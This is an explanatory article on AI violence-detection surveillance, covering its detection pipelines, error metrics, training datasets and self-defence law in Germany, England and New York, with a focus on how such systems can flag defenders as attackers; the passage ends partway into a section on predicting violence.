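# Predicting crime from AI video surveillance, and the risk of wrongly flagging people who defend themselves

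## What the cameras are asked to do, and what counts as self-defence

AI video surveillance is the use of software to watch camera footage, alone or alongside human operators. Police forces, transport operators and private security firms use it for purposes ranging from counting passengers to spotting abandoned bags. Some of the software looks for violence. It scores each stretch of video and alerts a person when the score passes a set threshold. That person decides whether to look closer, call a guard or send an officer. Vendors sell some of these products as a way to stop violence before it starts.

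A person fighting off an attack makes many of the same movements as the attacker, such as pushing, grabbing and hitting. The law treats the two in opposite ways, largely because of facts that movement alone does not establish, such as who threatened whom first. An alert can therefore correctly report violence but still send a guard towards the wrong person.

### Three things called predictive policing

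People use the phrase "predictive policing" for three practices that run on different data.

Place-based prediction forecasts where crime will occur. A program takes police records of past crimes, usually the type, place and time of each, and ranks small areas by how likely another crime is to happen there soon. The output does not name any individuals. Commanders then send patrols to the highest-ranked areas. PredPol, an American product of the 2010s, marked out squares about 150 metres on a side.

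Person-based prediction forecasts which individuals will be involved in crime. The best-known example is the Strategic Subject List, which the Chicago police used in the 2010s. It gave people a single score from 0 to 500 for their risk of shooting someone or being shot, so the problem of confusing attackers with victims predates AI video surveillance.

Inference from live video does not need criminal records. The software uses what people are doing on camera to predict seconds ahead, whereas older methods predict days or months ahead. Its errors come from the limits of its camera angles and of the labels that human annotators put on its training footage, while place-based and person-based forecasts inherit the errors in police records.

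### Detecting, anticipating, identifying

Behaviour detection software classifies what people in a video are doing, such as hitting or falling, without needing to know who they are. Anticipation means raising an alert before the violent act begins. The two are separated by the onset, which is the moment annotators say the violent event starts. An alert two seconds after the first punch is therefore detection, and a product that "prevents" violence may only be detecting it quickly enough for someone to step in.

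Identification is a separate task that matches a face or other physical trait to a known person. It can follow detection, as when a detector flags an unknown person in a scuffle and an operator runs the face through a database to find a name. If the detector or the operator picked the wrong person, accurate face recognition makes the mistake worse by attaching it to a named individual.

None of these tasks includes role assignment, which means deciding who in a violent scene is the attacker, who is the defender and who is a bystander. The attacker starts the unlawful violence, and the defender uses force to stop it. Datasets often call them "aggressor" and "victim". A detector can do everything its maker promised without assigning roles, because the label "fight" applies to the whole clip.

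### How to count the errors

Suppose a transport operator tests a violence detector on 1,000 short clips, 50 of which show real violence, and gets these counts.

| | Violence in the clip | No violence in the clip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| No alert | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 60 alerts in the middle column are false positives, alerts about something the system is not meant to find, such as a hug or teenagers play-fighting. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share of real events that produce an alert, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The base rate is how often the event occurs in the footage, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. An ordinary platform camera would record violence far less often than that.

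Precision and recall both change when the operator moves the threshold. Researchers often report the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a model scores a random violent video above a random normal one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two violent clips score 0.9 and 0.4, and two normal clips score 0.6 and 0.1, the violent clip scores higher in three of the four violent-normal pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Because the AUC does not take the base rate into account, an operator cannot work out from a high AUC how many of next week's alerts will be false.

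The table has no cell for wrong-person errors, in which an alert correctly reports violence but the defender or a bystander is treated as the attacker. Suppose that in 10 of the 40 correct alerts, the guard who responds grabs the person who was under attack. Those 10 alerts still count as correct in the top left cell, so they raise the precision.

### A woman on a platform

A man follows a woman onto a station platform. She raises her arms, shoves him away, and then picks up a bottle. The camera covers only part of the platform, and she first comes into view as she shoves him.

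In the recording, the woman pushes the man before he touches her, and she is the only one who picks up a weapon. A detector that sent an alert at this point would be working correctly, and an operator who replayed the clip from its first frame would see the same events. Whether she has committed a crime depends on facts that are mostly from before the clip begins.

### The legal test

The law generally lets a person use force against an unlawful attack on themselves or someone else if the attack is under way or about to happen and force is necessary to stop it. Most legal systems also require the force to be proportionate to the threat. Funk, in *What U.S. Law Reformers Can Learn From Germany’s Value-Explicit Approach*, describes necessity, imminence and proportionality as limits that almost all legal systems recognise. The details differ between systems, and some of these differences would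 change the outcome for the woman with the bottle.

Germany has the shortest rule. Section 32 of its code, in the English translation juris' *Criminal Code* (1998), covers "any defensive action which is necessary to avert a present unlawful attack" on the defender or someone else. English law rests on judges' decisions, supplemented by some statute. According to the official notes to section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*, that section is a gloss on the existing law and leaves the reasonable-force test unchanged. American states vary. In New York, for example, a person may use force to the extent that they reasonably believe it necessary to defend against the use, or imminent use, of unlawful force, under Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 35.15*.

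**Belief.** The man on the platform might only have wanted to return a phone the woman had dropped, and she might have mistaken him for an attacker.

An English jury would judge her on the facts as she genuinely believed them to be, even if her belief was unreasonable, unless it came from drink or drugs she had chosen to take. The jury would then decide for itself whether the shove was a reasonable response to what she believed was happening. The Court of Appeal set out the questions in this order in *Keane & Anor, R. v* (2010).

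New York is stricter. New York Courts' *Justification*, the model instruction that judges read to juries, requires that the defendant actually believed she needed to defend herself, and that a reasonable person in her position, knowing what she knew, would have believed it too. A mistaken belief still counts if it meets both requirements.

German law starts from the actual facts. If there was no real attack, there is no self-defence, and the shove is unlawful. But under the prevailing view that Funk describes, a person who misreads the facts in good faith has not committed an intentional offence, though she may still be liable for negligence.

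All three systems allow a person to strike first in self-defence. *Self-Defence and the Prevention of Crime*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, states that no rule requires a person to wait to be struck. In New York, the "initial aggressor" is the first person to use force or threaten its imminent use, and insults alone do not count. A person who strikes first is not the initial aggressor if they reasonably believed that the other was about to use force.

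A German self-defence case would be a hard test for any violence detector. In October 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2025) ruled on a brawl between two groups in a car park outside a disco. One man had a knife with a 13-centimetre blade and was pushing the defendant's friend backwards. A second man, who had just started a scuffle by slamming a car door against a woman, was walking towards the pair. The defendant, an experienced boxer, hit both men from behind. He kicked the armed man, who was trying to get up with the knife still in his hand. Then a woman rushed at the defendant with her hands stretched out at neck height, and he punched her in the face.

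The court accepted every one of those blows as lawful. It held that an attack is already "present" when someone's behaviour can turn directly into injury and waiting would endanger the defence or expose the defender to serious harm. On video, the boxer would look like the most violent person in the car park. A few seconds later he did commit crimes. He stamped on the head of the man who no longer had the knife, slashed his face with it, and then stabbed the second man where he lay. He returned to the second man about 22 seconds after first striking him.

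English law requires force used in self-defence to be reasonable, which the Court of Appeal treats as meaning proportionate. The law makes allowance for panic. CPS guidance quotes an old judgment that a person under attack cannot "weigh to a nicety" the force they use. If they did only what they honestly and instinctively thought necessary, that is strong evidence that they acted reasonably.

German courts judge self-defence by the means used, and weigh the harm done against the harm threatened only where the mismatch is gross. The BGH (2024) described a necessary defence as the mildest one available that ends the attack at once and for good. According to Funk, a defender with a weapon should normally threaten to use it first, if there is time and the warning does not add to the danger. A woman who picks up a bottle and holds it where her attacker can see it may therefore be showing the restraint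 that a German court looks for, although the footage shows her arming herself.

New York has extra rules for deadly force. If a court treated swinging the bottle at the man's head as deadly force, the woman would need a reasonable belief that he was using or about to use deadly force, or that he was committing one of a short list of crimes that includes robbery, kidnapping and forcible rape. On the first ground, she would also have to retreat if she knew she could do so in complete safety. English law treats a failure to retreat as one factor among others. German law imposes no general duty to retreat, with exceptions such as when the attacker is a child or the defender provoked the attack.

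**Defending someone else.** Suppose a passenger comes round the corner, sees a woman with a bottle facing a man with empty hands, and tackles her. Like the operator, he has inferred that she is the attacker. English law would judge him on what he honestly believed. In New York his belief must be reasonable, and he counts as an initial aggressor only if he helped start the violence or should have known that the man he was protecting had started it.

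In Germany the passenger would have no right to defend the man, because nobody can use self-defence against a person who is acting lawfully. The BGH applied this rule to the woman who ran at the boxer. She may have been trying to rescue her companion, but the boxer's force against that companion was lawful at the time, so her rush was an unlawful attack. The passenger would have to rely on the rules about mistakes instead.

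A person who starts the violence generally loses the right to self-defence but can regain it. In New York, the initial aggressor regains it by withdrawing and effectively communicating the withdrawal to the other person, if that person keeps fighting anyway. In England, the Court of Appeal has held that an aggressor regains it only if the victim's response is so disproportionate that the two have in effect swapped roles. An aggressor who is merely losing to a victim's reasonable defence does not qualify. Someone who taunts another person into throwing a punch to get an excuse to hit back has no defence.

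In Germany, provoking an attack can limit or remove the right to self-defence. In February 2025 the BGH (2025) held that a person who engineers an attack in order to injure the attacker under cover of self-defence generally has no right to it. Lesser provocation narrows the right, so the defender may have to get out of the way first or accept a less certain means of protection. The case concerned a man who got out of his car at night with an open knife in his hand to ask a teenager about a lost phone. The teenager hit him in the face, and he stabbed the teenager to death. The trial court acquitted him because he may have acted out of fear. The BGH ordered a new trial and told the next court to consider whether the open knife was itself a silent threat that provoked the punch. Whether a bottle in the woman's hand counts for or against her could likewise depend on whether she was already holding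 it when the man came near her.

Force that begins as lawful self-defence can become unlawful partway through. New York's courts added an instruction on this in October 2025. Its notes cite the case of a police officer who lawfully shot and disarmed an attacker, then fired again after a five-second pause and killed him. The evidence was enough to charge the officer with reckless manslaughter.

Courts also make the opposite mistake and end the right to self-defence too early. In January 2025 the BGH (2025) overturned the manslaughter conviction of a man who had stabbed a housemate after the housemate came to his door and punched him in the face. The BGH found that the trial judges had treated the attack as over without establishing that it was. An attack continues as long as there is an immediate threat that it will be repeated. This depends on the attacker's intentions and the danger he still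 poses, not on what the defender fears. In the platform example, the man's intentions after the shove therefore matter legally. If he is about to come at the woman again, the attack is still going on when she reaches for the bottle.

### What a silent camera may not hold

The Keane case shows how much can depend on a few words even when the camera has a clear view of the blow. The defendant had argued with a young woman at a petrol station and knocked her down. The driver who was giving them both a lift came over to speak to him, and the defendant punched the driver, who fell and suffered serious head injuries. A time-lapse camera on the forecourt recorded the driver walking up with both hands in his pockets, a push by the defendant, and the driver turning away and then back. The driver's right hand moved at about the moment the punch landed, while his left hand stayed in his pocket throughout.

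That is more than most operators will ever have, and it did not decide the legal question. The defendant admitted saying "What are you going to do about it?" while the driver's back was turned. The Court of Appeal explained that he had no defence if he meant this as a provocation, but could rely on self-defence if the words were innocent. The pictures could not have shown which he meant. The judges upheld the conviction.

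The woman on the platform would need several facts of this sort. One is whether the man threatened her before she came into view. In New York, a threat could make him the initial aggressor even though she made the first contact. Another is whether he had been violent before and whether she knew it. The New York instruction lets jurors consider that knowledge when they decide whether her fear was reasonable. It also lets them use his earlier threats as evidence of who started the violence, even if she never heard about them. A third is whether there was a safe way off the platform and whether she knew of it.

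Better equipment would supply some of this. A camera on the stairs might show the man following her, and a microphone might pick up a threat, but someone would still have to ask her about her state of mind and her history with him. At trial in England or New York, the prosecution must disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt, so gaps in the recording can help her. In Germany, under the February 2025 judgment, trial courts should not accept a defendant's account merely because nothing refutes it; they must weigh it as critically as any other evidence. Courts apply these rules months after the event, while the operator who receives the alert has only a few seconds of video, starting with a shove.

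## How software turns footage into an alert

The operator sees the woman's shove because software gave that stretch of video a high score. Published systems produce this score in four main ways. Some reduce people to stick figures and classify how the figures move. Some label short clips as violent or normal. Others learn from long videos to pick out unusual moments. The newest describe the scene in words and rate the description. Every system then needs a rule for when its scores trigger an alert to a human.

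### Stick figures

A pose pipeline works in stages, and each stage uses the output of the one before. Aparicio Borjas, Elías Nieto and colleagues (2026), in *Human Activity Recognition Method for Moderate Violence Detection*, describe one that fits the platform example closely, because it looks only for pushing. The researchers, most of them at Mexico's National Polytechnic Institute, chose pushes because minor scuffles often lead to worse violence. Their pipeline runs like this:

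1. A detector draws a box around every person in the frame. The researchers trained it on 1,600 hand-labelled images from a fixed street camera.
2. A tracker gives each box a number and tries to keep the same number on the same person from frame to frame.
3. A pose model marks 17 points on each body, such as the shoulders, elbows and hips. The pipeline drops the points on the face and keeps the rest.
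4. A short calculation turns the points into angles, which measure how far the torso tilts and how far the arms stretch out.
5. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote (here 100 of them), takes the angles and outputs "push" or "normal". It considers only events that involve two different people, so that a man who trips over his own suitcase does not count as a push.

Each angle comes from three points A, B and C, with B at the corner:

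$$\theta = \cos^{-1}\left(\frac{\vec{BA}\cdot\vec{BC}}{\|\vec{BA}\|\,\|\vec{BC}\|}\right)$$

Suppose A is the woman's hip, B is her shoulder, 50 pixels directly above the hip, and C is her elbow. When her arm hangs straight down, the angle at B is 0 degrees. When her elbow is 30 pixels in front of her shoulder and 5 pixels below it, the angle is about 81 degrees. The angle would be much the same whether she was fending someone off or pointing at a departure board.

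The researchers chose these angles after watching surveillance footage. They noticed that a sharply tilted torso can mean something has forced the body out of position, and that people often stretch their arms out horizontally in an altercation. The tilt therefore mostly indicates the person being pushed, and the stretched arms mostly indicate the person pushing. The pipeline stores the angles separately for each numbered person, so it has some of the information needed to tell the two apart. But it then discards that information and outputs one yes-or-no answer for the whole event.

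Aparicio Borjas and colleagues tested the pipeline on three sets of clips, half of them pushes and half normal movement.

| Camera position | Clips in the set | Normal clips called a push | Pushes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the people | 90 | 9% | 8% |
| High up, medium distance | 42 | 0% | 25% |
| High up, distant panoramic view | 88 | 31% | 22% |

The researchers used 80% of the clips for training, which left so few for testing that the 0% could be luck. The camera setup in the bottom row is the most like a real station's, and with it the software mistook almost a third of normal clips for pushes. They blame distance, steep angles and changing light, which make people's joints harder to locate. The paper's abstract reports a precision of 0.98 for the close-up camera, but the error rates in the table give about 0.91 when half the clips are pushes.

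The paper's conclusion describes joint angles and torso tilt as robust indicators of "aggressive intent", but the experiment could not have shown this. Its clips were labelled only as pushing or normal movement, so it could not test whether an attacker's push has different angles from a defender's.

Pose pipelines also work poorly on fights. When two people grapple, their bodies hide each other's joints, and the tracker can swap their ID numbers. A swap does little harm if the system only reports an action such as "push". But if a vendor used the same tracks to decide who attacked whom and a swap happened halfway through, the system would attribute the attacker's later blows to the defender.

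### Short clips

A clip classifier skips the joints. It takes a few seconds of video and outputs the probability that they contain violence.

*Vi-SAFE* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. The first finds the people in each frame and keeps only the areas around them, which removes most of the background. The second divides the clip into several stretches, takes a frame or short snippet from each, and combines what it extracts into a single list of numbers describing the whole clip. A final layer weights those numbers, adds them up and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

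The researchers tested Vi-SAFE on RWF-2000, a collection of 2,000 five-second surveillance clips, half of them violent. They trained it on 1,600 clips and tested it on the other 400. Over five runs, it labelled an average of 88% of the test clips correctly, so it got about 48 wrong per run, compared with about 200 for random guessing. The second part alone, without the cut-outs of people, scored 77%. A pose method in the same comparison scored 87.8%, so on this dataset classifying from stick figures was about as accurate as classifying from pixels.

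The classifier receives images only of people the detector finds. In a separate test on images of pedestrians, the slimmed-down version of Vi-SAFE's person detector had a recall of 0.66, meaning it missed about a third of the people. If it missed the man on the platform, the classifier would receive pictures that show the woman lunging but not the man.

An older classifier, published together with the dataset in *RWF-2000* (Cheng, Cai and Li, 2019), reached 87.25% accuracy but has a different weakness. It measures movement across the clip and crops the video to the area with the most movement. That is a sensible way to find a fight, but on the platform the fastest movement is the woman's shove, and a man who walks up slowly and stands too close hardly registers.

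A program that samples only a few frames from a clip can also miss the violence. Jung, Song and colleagues (2025), who work at the company PIA-SPACE, point out in *Short-Window Sliding Learning for Real-Time Violence Detection via LLM-based Auto-Labeling* that existing violence clips last 5 to 30 seconds, while the violent act itself takes up only one or two. They therefore cut their training videos into windows of one or two seconds and used every frame they could. Google's Gemini wrote a caption for each window, such as "a scene of people pushing each other", and three people spent about 40 hours each correcting the captions. The team then used the windows and corrected captions to train a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images or video in words.

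Their best version scored 95.25% on RWF-2000, while the model with no extra training scored 78.5%. Training it on long videos with one label each lowered the score to 55.75%, barely better than guessing. When the team cut the same videos into short windows and labelled each one, the score rose to 83.25%, so labelling the right moment evidently matters a great deal.

Shorter windows made the software better at detecting violence, but they also removed most of the evidence about who started it. This puts defenders at a disadvantage that an accuracy score does not measure. A two-second window that contains the woman's shove contains almost nothing else. If another camera had filmed the man following her down the stairs, that footage would fall into earlier windows, and the classifier would score each of those separately as normal.

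### Long videos with one label

Marking the start and end of every violent act in thousands of videos takes a very long time. Anomaly detectors avoid most of that work by training on videos that each carry a single label, either "normal" or "contains something abnormal somewhere". They must learn to locate the abnormal part without labels that show where it is.

*Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) introduced the method that many later detectors adapted, along with UCF-Crime, a dataset that researchers still use to compare detectors. The program divides each video into 32 segments. An existing video network turns every 16 frames into 4,096 numbers that describe appearance and motion, and the program averages these over each segment. A small neural network then uses the averages to give each segment a score between 0 and 1.

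Since nobody has marked the segment with the crime in it, the training program compares whole videos. It treats each video as a "bag" of segments and assumes that an abnormal bag holds at least one abnormal segment, while a normal bag holds none. Researchers call this multiple-instance learning. The program takes one abnormal video and one normal video, computes a penalty called the ranking loss, and adjusts the network to make the penalty smaller:

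$$l = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \max_{i} f(V_a^i) + \max_{i} f(V_n^i)\Big) + \lambda_1 \sum_i \big(f(V_a^i) - f(V_a^{i+1})\big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i f(V_a^i)$$

Here $V_a^i$ is segment number $i$ of the abnormal video, $V_n^i$ is the same for the normal video, and $f$ is the network's score.

The part in large brackets is the ranking penalty. It compares the highest segment score from each video and shrinks as the abnormal video's score rises relative to the normal video's. If the top segments score 0.7 in the abnormal video and 0.4 in the normal one, the penalty is 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7. If they score 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.2. The penalty reaches zero only when the abnormal video's top segment scores 1 and the normal video's scores 0.

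The sum of squares penalises sudden jumps in score between neighbouring segments, because events in a video usually build and fade. The last sum penalises high scores anywhere in the abnormal video, on the assumption that most of it shows nothing unusual. Both terms have a weight of 0.00008 ($\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$), and together they raised the AUC on UCF-Crime only from 0.744 to 0.754. The AUC on this benchmark compares single frames, not whole videos.

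Suppose the training set includes a video, labelled "assault", of a man following and attacking a woman who fights back. The ranking part raises the score of whichever segment already scores highest. The formula doesn't distinguish his attack from her defence, so if her blows are bigger and clearer, the segment showing them gets the higher score. The last sum slightly lowers every segment's score, including that of the one where he follows her. A network trained on many such videos can end up treating self-defence as a typical sign of assault and following someone as normal.

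The 2018 detector missed a burglary because the scene was dark, and raised false alarms over insects flying in front of the lens and a crowd gathering to watch a relay race. Scores have improved a lot since then. *MoG-VLM* (Dawoud, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) lists a trained detector with an AUC of 0.91 on the same dataset. These scores measure only how well a detector finds abnormal frames.

Some of these detectors also need the whole video before they can score any part of it. That works for checking uploads to a website, but not for a live camera, where the footage is still arriving. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Not only Look, but also Listen*, had this problem with their own violence detector, so they trained a second, simpler network to imitate the main one using only the footage so far.

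### Scenes described in words

A vision-language model can score a video without training on violence footage, because it can describe what is happening and a language model can judge the description. Dawoud and colleagues' system, MoG-VLM, works this way.

The program takes one frame per second and measures how much the picture is changing. When movement jumps well above its recent level, the program takes three frames per second instead. A vision-language model describes each frame, and a separate language model rates each description from 0 (completely normal) to 1 (highly abnormal). The second model never receives the image, so anything the description leaves out has no effect on the rating. "A woman pushes a man" and "a woman pushes away a man who has cornered her" could both describe the same frame accurately, but they might receive different ratings.

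If a frame scores above 0.5, the program checks the previous five frames. If those also average above 0.5, it checks the previous 15, and if those do too, the previous 30, which is about one second of ordinary video. A second model describes stretches of 64 frames, about two seconds each, and the program blends the two sets of ratings.

Dawoud and colleagues designed the search through earlier frames to find when an event happened and to save computing time, not to investigate causes. It stops as soon as it reaches calm footage, but an operator would have to see the calm few seconds before the first shove to understand why the woman shoved him.

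MoG-VLM reached an AUC of 0.843 on UCF-Crime, below the best trained detectors. On XD-Violence, a larger collection of violent and non-violent videos, it reached 0.919, higher than every trained detector in the comparison. Its performance depends heavily on the type of event. Within UCF-Crime, its AUC was 0.948 for assault but only 0.598 for shoplifting, which involves little unusual movement.

In one road accident video, the system missed the brief moment of impact, then gave high scores to the long stretch in which the victim lay on the ground. An assault video in another dataset also kept a high score after the blows had stopped, for the same reason. The researchers consider this useful, and it is useful for sending an ambulance, but it is risky for a defender. If the alert arrives after she has knocked her attacker down, the operator first sees a man on the ground and a woman standing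 over him.

The obvious way to get an anomaly score from a vision-language model is to ask whether the scene is abnormal and count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (Song and Lee, 2026) shows how much information this loses. Before a model answers, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.56 for one scene and 0.94 for another, both scenes score 1. An operator who is getting too many alerts cannot raise the threshold to remove only some of them, because every "yes" has the same score.

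Song and Lee tested four models on UCF-Crime, comparing their yes-or-no answers with the underlying probabilities. When false alarms were limited to at most 1% of normal frames, the answers caught 1.00% of abnormal frames on average, while the probabilities caught 16.46%, or about one in six. Asking for a finer rating helps only partly, because the models used about 13 or 14 of the 91 ratings available between 0.0 and 9.0. A vendor whose model returns only words could ask the same question many times and average the answers. This brought the results closer to those from the probabilities, but they were still worse after 256 samples per scene.

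### From a score to an alert

Raw scores jump around from moment to moment, so most systems smooth them. The usual method replaces each score with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with the nearest scores counting most. Suppose the scores over five seconds are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and the program gives each score a weight of one half and the scores on either side a quarter each. The peak of 0.9 drops to about 0.58. If the alert threshold is 0.6, smoothing prevents an alert that the raw scores would have triggered.

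Smoothing removes many false alarms caused by odd single frames. It also improves benchmark results considerably. In MoG-VLM, the final smoothing step raised the AUC on UCF-Crime from 0.780 to 0.843, although it added no new evidence about what was in the video. Song and Lee found that smoothing also makes up for some of what a model loses by giving plain answers, because averaging neighbouring scores breaks many of the ties between them.

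Smoothing favours events that last. Three seconds of struggle with scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 would still reach 0.85 in the middle and easily pass the same threshold. An attacker's single quick punch may produce a spike that averaging pulls below the threshold, while the victim's longer effort to get free stays above it. The alert would then show the time of the resistance instead of the punch. Smoothing can also delay an alert, since an average that includes later scores can't be calculated until those scores are available.

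Next, the program compares the smoothed score with the threshold. Research papers mostly report the AUC and give little guidance on where to set the threshold, so an operator has to choose a value on site by weighing missed fights against wasted calls.

Mandal, Patra and Mahant (2026), in *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning*, describe a system at an Indian technical university that begins with a detector for guns, knives and blunt objects such as iron rods and wooden sticks. If the detector's confidence passes a threshold, the program collects about five seconds' worth of selected frames from before, during and after the detection. A vision-language model quickly checks a few of them, and if they look suspicious, it analyses the scene more fully and writes a report. The program then rates the threat as low, medium, high or critical and sends the report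 by email and as a desktop notification. A cooldown stops the system from repeatedly analysing the same object.

The researchers tested only the object detector, on 1,588 images. It had a precision of 0.857 and a recall of 0.757. They did not measure how often the written reports were accurate or whether events rated "critical" were worse than those rated "low", although these reports and ratings would influence a guard most.

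The design also starts from the weapon. A woman who pulls a knife away from her attacker would be holding it in many of the frames the model receives. If he grabbed it back during the cooldown, the system might not run a second analysis. A written report could at least record that the knife had changed hands, which a score alone cannot do. Researchers have separately tested whether vision-language models correctly identify the attacker.

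### Where the training footage comes from

Public violence datasets mostly come from the internet. Three of them appear again and again in the research.

| Dataset | Size | Source | Labels for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 1,900 videos, 128 hours | Surveillance footage from YouTube and LiveLeak | One per video: normal or abnormal |
| XD-Violence | 4,754 videos, 217 hours | Films and YouTube, with sound | One to three types of violence per violent video |
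| RWF-2000 | 2,000 clips, under 3 hours | Surveillance footage from YouTube | One per clip: violent or non-violent |

The collectors had to decide what counted as violence, and none of them used a legal test. For RWF-2000, Cheng and colleagues accepted any activity they subjectively judged to be violent. Wu and colleagues started XD-Violence from the World Health Organization's definition, which covers intentional force likely to injure someone. A lawful punch in self-defence fits that definition. Wu and colleagues remarked that nobody had proposed a general enough definition of a violent event, and settled on six categories: abuse, car accidents, explosions, fighting, riots and shooting.

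UCF-Crime has 13 categories of abnormal event, including "arrest", so a video of a police officer lawfully holding someone down goes into the same abnormal group as a video of an assault. This grouping makes sense if the aim is to find moments worth a human's attention. It also means that a high score from a detector trained on UCF-Crime was never intended to indicate wrongdoing.

The online footage used in tests is clearer than most real footage, partly because of how it was selected. Sultani and colleagues discarded videos in which the abnormal event was not clear. The tests therefore probably include few scuffles where a viewer cannot tell whether two people are fighting or fooling around, but such scuffles will occur on station platforms.

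Cheng and colleagues compared ten violence datasets, including their own, and six of them labelled only the video or clip as a whole. The other four labelled individual frames, which show when the violence happened but do not by themselves show who was responsible. One of those four, RE-DID, also has boxes around the participants and a number for each person, so it at least distinguishes them from one another.

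Each training clip gets one label, so in a "violent" clip of a man attacking a woman who punches him to get away, the label covers both his blows and hers. Training pushes the classifier to give the whole clip a high score, regardless of which movements produce that score. The non-violent clips do not correct this, because they show people walking, talking or hugging, and any clip with a real fight in it is labeled violent even if one person is defending themselves. The classifier therefore gets no examples in which a defender's punch is labeled differently from an attacker's.

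**Acted scenes.** Researchers have long used actors when real footage was scarce. The BOSS dataset shows actors performing harassment and panic on a train. For the SBU Kinect Interaction dataset, seven people paired up to push, kick, punch and hug each other in front of a depth-sensing camera.

The police in Mannheim, a south-west German city that has tested behaviour detection since 2018, have taken this much further. They found very little public data for training the software, so officers act out fights themselves. They have produced 2,000 scenes so far and plan to reach 10,000, according to Kurz's *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah* (2026), a commentary on the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org. The officers kick each other and fall over on purpose, and Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Überwachung mit KI* (2026) describes them as fighting to a script.

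Kurz doubts that police officers, who are not stunt performers, can reproduce the dynamics of a real brawl. The only training clip on public display, in a Mannheim museum, gives this doubt some support. Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Für die Überwachungs-KI gibt es nie genug Gewalt*, writes that the officers in it look sluggish and hold back their punches and kicks. The clip also shows the stick figures that the software uses to classify movement. An officer who pulls a punch has a different arm angle and speed from a frightened person hitting as hard as she can, so the stick figures in the training data reflect the acting.

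Staged scenes have a big advantage over internet clips because the script determines who attacks whom. Mannheim's police could label the attacker and the defender in every scene with almost no extra effort, and could film the same scuffle twice with the roles reversed. It is not public whether they do. They classify the training videos as confidential, and they did not answer netzpolitik.org's question about the 17 activity patterns that the software is supposed to recognise.

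**Generated scenes.** In Berlin, the software that monitors the square at Kottbusser Tor learned mostly from AI-generated videos, along with some real scenes. Schwarzbeck reports that each training scene is labelled as either behaviour to tolerate or behaviour that should trigger an alarm. A spokesperson for the manufacturer, Staige, said generated video lets the company expand its training set systematically and respect data protection, without using footage from the place being monitored. This is a benefit because the alternative is to collect recordings of actual victims.

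However, generated footage of violence may not look much like real violence. Staige's website showed three generated clips in which its software had apparently detected a fight. According to Schwarzbeck, the figures did not seem to touch each other, and in some of the footage tram doors opened at full speed and people hopped like hares. Heiko Paulheim, a professor of data science in Mannheim, compared the approach to training a cat detector on children's drawings and then using it on photographs. He expects such a detector to always perform worse than one trained on photographs.

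Paulheim's other concern is that a video generator trained on YouTube may reproduce patterns common there, including good lighting, young performers and perhaps the stereotype of the dark-skinned attacker. If the generated attackers tend to have darker skin, a classifier that works from pixels could link skin colour to an alarm and flag the wrong person. A pose pipeline is less exposed to this problem because the angles do not include skin colour, though its earlier stages still have to find each person in the picture. Nobody outside the company can check how far this applies in Berlin until the training videos are public. Netzpolitik.org has filed a freedom of information request for them.

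### The woman on the platform, stage by stage

Suppose the station runs the push detector from Mexico City and has added smoothing and an alert. The camera hangs high on a wall, as in the hardest of the three tests.

The woman comes into view with her arms already up, and the detector draws a box around her. The man is still half outside the picture, so he may get no box for the first few frames. Until he has one, the software records only one person moving her arms and sends no alert, because a push needs two people.

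Then he steps fully into view. The tracker labels her person 14 and him person 15. The pose model marks their joints, with some error because the two people appear small and are seen from above. Her hands land on his chest. Her shoulder angle is about 81 degrees, and his torso tips backwards as he loses his balance. These are the two signs the researchers associated with pushing, and the random forest outputs "push".

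A few more frames give the same result, so the smoothed score passes the threshold. The operator receives a message with the camera number, the time, and a clip that starts just before the shove.

She picks up the bottle. The 17 body points do not include held objects, so the bottle doesn't affect the software's output unless she swings it. The operator notices it immediately, on a screen that already shows the label "push".

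If the man had shoved her instead, person 15 would have had the outstretched arms and person 14 the tilted torso, but the operator would have received the same message.

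## Whether an attack can be predicted before it starts

On the platform, the operator's message arrived after the shove. A message a few seconds earlier would have given a guard more time, and the attached clip might have shown the man following the woman. Vendors who promise to prevent violence are promising this earlier warning.

### What counts as a prediction

Anticipation software must use only the frames recorded up to the moment it gives a score. Researchers can accidentally break this rule. *Can We Anticipate Violence?* (Penchala, Mujawar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 2009 pre-fight classifier used a window of video centred on the current frame, so its input could include the start of the fight. Smoothing a score by averaging it with later scores also breaks the rule, because the later scores use later frames.

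The next thing to measure is the lead time, which is the gap between the alert and the onset:

$$\text{lead time} = t_{\text{onset}} - t_{\text{alert}}$$

If annotators mark the start of an attack at 14 seconds into a video, an alert at 11 seconds has a lead time of three seconds. An alert at 16 seconds has a lead time of minus two seconds and counts as detection rather than prediction.

A long lead time means little without a fixed false-alarm rate, because a program that sent an alert every ten seconds would warn of every attack in advance. Testers therefore need to set the threshold so that normal footage produces an agreed number of alerts, perhaps one per camera per day, and then count how many attacks the software flags before they start, and how early. *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (Ganesh, 2026) defines a criterion of this kind but uses it only to analyse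 failures. Its main results, like those of most other studies, are AUCs.

Penchala and colleagues note that researchers usually count every frame before an attack starts as normal. On the usual benchmarks, an alert two seconds before a punch is therefore a false alarm and lowers the system's score.

Some tests that sound as if they measure prediction also measure detection. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026), a benchmark for video assistants, includes a task called Crime Alert. The model must give one warning per surveillance video, at the earliest moment when the criminal or suspicious behaviour is visible enough to identify. A model that does this well detects the behaviour quickly once it has begun.

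### People guessing what happens next

Psychologists have tested whether people can predict violence from camera footage. They show observers real CCTV clips that stop just before an incident, along with similar clips where no incident followed, and ask what happened next.

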